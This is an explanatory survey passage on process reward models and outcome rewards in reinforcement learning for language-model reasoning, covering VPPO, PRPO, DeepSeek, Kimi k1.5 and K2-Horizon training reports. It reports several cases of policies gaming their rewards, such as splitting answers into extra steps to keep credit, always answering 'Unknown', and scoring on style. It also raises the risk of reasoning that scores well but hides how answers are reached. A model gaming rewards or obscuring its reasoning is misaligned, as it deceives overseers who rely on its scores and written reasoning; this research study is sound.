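On 1,700 failed solutions from ProcessBench, the PRM correctly identified the first error 63% of the time. It reported an error too early in 25% of cases, too late in 7%, and not at all in 5%. A late report is the most harmful because it rewards a wrong step. An early report penalizes any correct steps between the false alarm and the real error, though Liu and colleagues regard it as safe because every rewarded step is still correct.

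Even this narrow use of the PRM created a loophole. The policy marked its own steps by writing "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. If a long step ended in an error, the whole step lost its credit, but if the policy split it into several short steps, those before the error kept theirs. The number of steps per answer rose sharply. Liu and colleagues stopped this by withholding credit from the end of the correct section, over a stretch as long as the prompt, so that extra steps just before the error earned no credit.

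#### Results

They compared VPPO with GRPO and with a reward that gives 80% of the weight to the average PRM score and 20% to the outcome. Accuracy is an average over eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem:

| Policy | Before training | GRPO | Average PRM score plus outcome | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2% | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8% | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
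| Qwen3-4B, short answers | 37.1% | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

The average PRM score lowered accuracy for all three policies, while VPPO raised it by 1.4 to 1.9 points over GRPO. VPPO also improved pass@128 on the AIME exams by 2.5 to 6.6 points, so the policies didn't only become more reliable on problems they could already solve. Each training step took about 1.1 times as long as with GRPO. The gains are small, and the paper doesn't report how much they vary between training runs, but every policy improved.

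VPPO applies its credit in every group, so these results don't show how much of the gain comes from all-fail groups. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simple tree of reasoning steps, VPPO reduces the number of samples needed from exponential to roughly linear in the number of steps. Like the proofs described earlier, theirs assumes that the step signal is correct.

### Tying step scores to the outcome

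A different approach keeps all the PRM's scores but shifts them according to the result. Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, first trained a seven-billion-parameter model on step scores alone and saw its answers shrink to meaningless short strings. Their method, process relative policy optimisation, adds the outcome back to every token:

$$A_t=\frac{r_t-0.5}{0.289}+\big(R-\bar R\big),$$

where $r_t$ is the PRM's score for the segment containing token t, R is the rollout's outcome reward, and $\bar R$ is the group's mean. The constants 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

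The three-step attempt with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 first gets advantages of +1.38, +1.04 and −1.04. If right answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get −1 and half the group succeeds, the outcome term subtracts 1 from each value, leaving +0.38, +0.04 and −2.04. The correct steps keep a small positive advantage, and the error gets a large penalty.

When every rollout in a group fails, R equals the mean and the outcome term disappears, apart from an extra penalty for long answers. PRM scores then determine the rest of the training signal, and an empty sentence with a score of 1 would get +1.73 on every token. This method protects least against misleading step scores in the groups where outcome rewards fail.

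On the 500-problem MATH benchmark, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 61.2% under GRPO to 64.4%, and that of a seven-billion-parameter model from 69.8% to 72.0%. But adding the average PRM score to the outcome reward gave 64.0% and 71.0%, and PURE gave 64.2% and 71.4%. For the smaller model, the method therefore solved only one or two more problems than these alternatives. Adding the average PRM score helped here but hurt in the VPPO comparison, so its effect seems to depend on the model and the training set-up.

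Ding and colleagues also found two choices that could ruin training:

- They divided each solution at up to five points where the policy was most uncertain about the next token. With equal-length segments, accuracy was 29.8% instead of 64.4%, and with random cuts it was 2.4%, far below the untrained model's 49.8%. A segment that mixes correct and wrong work gets one score for both.
- They normalised the scores with fixed constants. When they used the mean and standard deviation of the current rollouts instead, accuracy rose at first and then fell to almost zero from the sixth pass over the data.

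A plausible explanation for the second failure is that most steps score close to the maximum as the policy improves. If the mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.02, a good step with a score of 0.90 gets an advantage of −2.5, compared with +1.38 under the fixed constants. Comparing steps only with each other can therefore penalize necessary steps for being slightly less certain than the rest.

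### Shortcuts under outcome rewards

Outcome rewards are harder to exploit than a PRM, but they can also favour saying nothing. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles in which a model must work out the price of a dish from a chain of statements about other prices. Half the puzzles are missing a statement, so the correct answer is "Unknown".

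Three small models trained with GRPO all ended up answering "Unknown" every time, which was right for every puzzle with a missing statement and wrong for all the others. At the start, the models solved fewer than 1% of the complete puzzles, so nearly all of the reward came from answering "Unknown". Once a model always gives this answer, every group is all-correct or all-fail, so the answer check provides no signal that could change its behavior.

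The remedy was to add a correct, program-generated derivation to each group of five rollouts. If all five fail, the derivation is the only success among six and gets an advantage of √5, or about +2.24. Accuracy on the complete puzzles rose from zero to 23%, 39% and 99% for the three models. Starting training with easier puzzles worked even better for one model but failed completely for another.

This method brings in outside information without a learned scorer that the policy could exploit. It needs a full solution to each training problem, which is easy to generate for artificial puzzles but often unavailable for other problems. The model also learns from only one derivation, while a step scorer can reward correct steps in any order or style.

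### Whether the reasoning stays informative

Step scores may also affect how much people can learn from a model's written reasoning, which overseers can read to look for mistakes or unwanted plans. If training rewards reasoning for making a good impression, the policy may learn to write steps that score well while reaching its answer in some other way, which would make the text less informative. Process supervision may instead make the reasoning easier to follow, because it rewards steps that people endorse, whereas outcome rewards don't require the reasoning to make sense. The effect depends largely on whether the scorer responds to a step's validity or its style. In the AIME experiment, 43% of the gain in score came from style.

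## What reports of large training runs show

Judging by their technical reports, developers of large models mostly avoid very low success rates rather than using step-level rewards to overcome them. They start from a strong base model, choose problems it can sometimes solve, and often train it on worked examples before reinforcement learning. Some recent runs use learned graders, mainly where no program can check the result, but these graders score whole proofs or answers rather than individual steps.

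### Why DeepSeek gave up on PRMs

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, from a base model with 671 billion parameters. The only rewards were for a correct result and for the required format. Each training step used GRPO on 32 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. Over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts, accuracy on the 2024 AIME exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

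This policy's success rate was well above zero when training began. If it had solved each problem 15.6% of the time, 93% of groups of 16 attempts would have contained a success. The true share was probably lower, because problems differ in difficulty. According to DeepSeek, the base model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select because its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code. Some web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

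DeepSeek lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

- It is hard to say what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and labels from people don't scale.
- A learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra compute and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding searches, but judged that their benefit in large-scale training did not justify the computation. It published no accuracy figures for these attempts and cautions that its failures do not rule out the approach.

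The controlled experiments on reward hacking support the third reason. The first reason matters less for agents and formal proofs, where each action or command is a natural step. The verdict is also based on a policy that could already earn outcome rewards, so it does not show whether a PRM would have helped a policy that could not.

DeepSeek also tried a tree search in which a value model guided the policy through partial answers, and then trained both models on the results. There were too many possible continuations to explore, and limiting the search at each point could trap it in poor solutions. The value model was also hard to train, the same difficulty that led to GRPO.

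Outcome rewards failed on some weaker models. In early trials, models with seven billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. DeepSeek attributes this to insufficient capacity and recommends larger models. However, it later trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, for about 10,000 updates. The trained model scored 22.3% on a test where the instruction-tuned version from Qwen2-Math's developer scored 7.9%. Size alone therefore can't explain the earlier failures. Better mathematical pretraining, which gives a higher starting success rate, is a plausible explanation, but DeepSeek did not test its effect separately.

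### Kimi k1.5 and the case for wrong turns

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), which Moonshot AI published in the same month, describes a similar choice. Its developers used neither a PRM nor a value model. They argued that a value model would penalise a wrong step even if the policy later recovered from it, although such detours teach the policy to correct itself. An outcome reward reinforces the whole solution, including the detour.

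This argument holds against an inaccurate value model, but not against an exact one. Exact step advantages leave the average update unchanged, so both methods discourage a wrong step equally on average, and the value model also rewards the later step that corrects it. The argument is stronger against a PRM that marks errors regardless of whether the policy can recover from them.

### Choosing problems within reach

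Kimi k1.5's training moved from easier problems to harder ones, with each problem's difficulty estimated from ten sampled answers. The trainer drew problems in proportion to 1 − s, where s is the policy's current success rate on the problem, so a problem the policy never solves comes up ten times as often as one it solves 90% of the time. GRESO instead visits unsolved problems less often. Kimi k1.5's weighting makes sense only if the policy can learn to solve most of the problems on which its success rate is low, which the gradual increase in difficulty should help to ensure.

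For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an automated agent built some of the training environments, such as a travel database, along with tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. In each environment, the agent started with a simple task, wrote a solution and a checking program, and then made the task harder step by step. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

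*VeriGraph* (2026), which describes a smaller research system for data analysis, uses a stricter filter. Its developers sampled eight rollouts per prompt and kept prompts with a success rate between 0.1 and 0.8, which means one to six successes. The two filters treat hard tasks very differently:

| True success rate | Chance of passing with 1–6 successes in 8 | Chance of passing with at least 1 success in 100 |
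|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | practically 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 1% |

DeepSeek's filter removes most tasks the model cannot solve but keeps many it rarely solves, so it reduces the number of all-fail groups without eliminating them. A task with a 1% success rate usually passes the filter, yet 85% of groups of 16 rollouts on it would contain no success. In a sample of 50 of the tasks that the filter kept, an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12%, and the best closed model tested solved 62%.

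DeepSeek's filter for search tasks worked in the opposite direction, removing easy questions. Several agents tried to answer each generated question, and DeepSeek kept it only if the reference answer was correct and all of the agents' answers were wrong. This would leave some questions with very low success rates. There were 50,275 search tasks, more than ten times the number of synthetic tasks that had to pass the 100-attempt filter. DeepSeek also added search questions from its existing training data.

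A filter's effect is hard to judge from a production run, but *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* offers a controlled comparison on small models. Its filter improved accuracy when the candidate problems' average predicted success rate was about 40%, but not when it was above 50%. To test this pattern, the researchers took a model that had gained nothing on a mixture of problems and trained it only on the hardest category. Over 24 random seeds, the filter cut all-fail groups from 45% to 30% and raised final accuracy from 40.9% to 42.0%. The uncertainty interval for this gain lay just above zero by one method and included zero by a more conservative one. Filtering out hard problems may therefore do more to save compute than to improve the final model.

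### Supervised starts

Developers often train a model on examples before reinforcement learning, but not always to raise its success rate. DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero without this step, and its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to follow. For the released R1 model, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand conversational solutions, mainly to make the reasoning readable. After this supervised stage, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%, and the final model reached 79.8% after further stages.

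DeepSeek-V3.2's supervised training before reinforcement learning addressed low success rates more directly. The model could reason at length and could use tools, but had not learned to do both in one attempt. DeepSeek prompted it to combine them and used the resulting examples for training. The combined behaviour was unreliable, but the model was "occasionally able to generate the desired trajectories", so reinforcement learning had some successful attempts to reward.

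*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes moving this preparation even earlier. The team trained six open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, and added examples of agents at work as soon as it began to extend the models' context length. The largest model then went into reinforcement learning without a separate supervised stage. It was trained on tasks in five areas, including search and tool use, and a verifier scored the outcomes. Afterwards, the team used supervised training on demonstrations to fix remaining weaknesses, such as difficulty with unfamiliar agent software.

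The smaller K2-Horizon models needed a different training order. For the models with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters, training on programming worked better after training on mathematics. In the smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, reinforcement learning on mathematics made the outputs lose variety, so the team alternated between mathematics and programming. As in the experiments on graphs and puzzles, success on one kind of task seems to have prepared the models for another.

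Training on a stronger model's solutions can also replace much of the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on outcome rewards for more than 10,000 steps. The same base model did significantly better on every benchmark when trained on R1's solutions instead. This passes on an ability efficiently, but another model has to acquire it first.

### Grading proofs

The developers of Kimi k1.5 excluded proof questions from training because a program that compares final answers can't check a proof. Ten months later, Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) trained a language model to grade proofs. This verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof, then gives the whole proof a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has only minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. The score depends on the reasoning, but the verifier doesn't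 provide a reward for each step.

The verifier was trained on proofs that mathematicians had scored. At first, its reward depended only on how close its score was to theirs, so it could receive full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly even if the problems it reported did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate.

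The policy that writes the proofs also has to grade its own work. If its proof gets a score of $s$ from the verifier and $s'$ from the policy itself, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m,$$

where $m$ is the quality of the self-assessment. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, and one with minor errors and an accurate assessment earns 0.62. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the policy describes the flaw correctly and 0 if it claims that the proof is complete.

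These rewards can differ even when every proof in a group fails. If four of eight failed proofs come with perfect self-assessments and the other four with false claims of success, standard GRPO gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the others −1. This teaches the policy to recognise failure but not to find a proof. In principle, it could even encourage the policy to leave obvious gaps in its proofs, because they are easier to describe than subtle errors. Scores of 0.5 for nearly correct proofs give more useful guidance, but only if the policy can write such proofs.

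Shao and colleagues also avoided two problems DeepSeek had earlier raised with PRMs, that labelling is difficult and that the models need retraining. As the policy improved, the verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the problems it reported. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no analysis found a genuine problem. Unclear cases went to experts or were left out. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

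The final model solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians, rather than the verifier used in training, graded the proofs. The model produced them through a large search that began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the proofs for up to 16 rounds. Because the search also affected the scores, they don't show how much the training reward contributed.

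### Rubrics and teachers

For tasks without a clear right answer, DeepSeek has used learned graders that score whole responses. In the final stage of R1's training, it used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. For DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model graded general tasks using a separate rubric for each prompt. Reasoning and agent tasks in the same run used rule-based outcome rewards, plus a length penalty and a reward for consistent language. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of notes on the company's next model, also describes using a language model to grade hard-to-verify tasks.

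On-policy distillation has brought back a denser signal in another form. A student model writes a response, and a teacher model's probabilities show which tokens the student should make more or less likely. The student gets feedback on every token, even if its final answer is wrong. DeepSeek used this method to combine separately trained experts into DeepSeek-V4, and the K2 Team used it for its smallest model. The method works much like an externally informed step score, but the teacher must already be good at the task. For DeepSeek-V4, the teachers were the experts, which had been trained with supervised training and GRPO.

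### What the reports can establish

A technical report can show that a training method worked at a scale few researchers can afford. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for instance, made large gains with outcome rewards and no step scores. DeepSeek did not publish a matching run with a process reward model (PRM), so this result doesn't show whether step scores would have helped further.

Developers also change many things at once. Besides new tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 has a new attention mechanism, a GRPO advantage that isn't divided by the standard deviation, and several fixes for unstable training. One fix ignores failed rollouts that the current policy has become much less likely to produce. Any of these changes could affect how well the model learns from rare successes, and the benchmark scores reflect their combined effect.

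Developers seldom publish failed attempts, so published recipes are a biased sample of what they have tried. DeepSeek did describe its unsuccessful PRM trials, but its January 2025 account predates most of the designs that limit reward hacking. Documentation is incomplete even for open-weight models. NVIDIA's description of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, lists the methods of collecting and labelling the training data as "undisclosed".

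Closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal much less about their rewards. DeepSeek observed in late 2025 that closed models were improving faster than open ones. Better step-level rewards could explain this trend, but so could more compute, better data or stronger base models. Whether these laboratories use PRMs in their largest runs is therefore a matter of speculation.

The K2 Team has released its training code, logs and 380 checkpoints, including intermediate ones from every stage of training. Other researchers could use them to restart a run from the same point with and without step scores, a comparison that reports of large runs usually lack.
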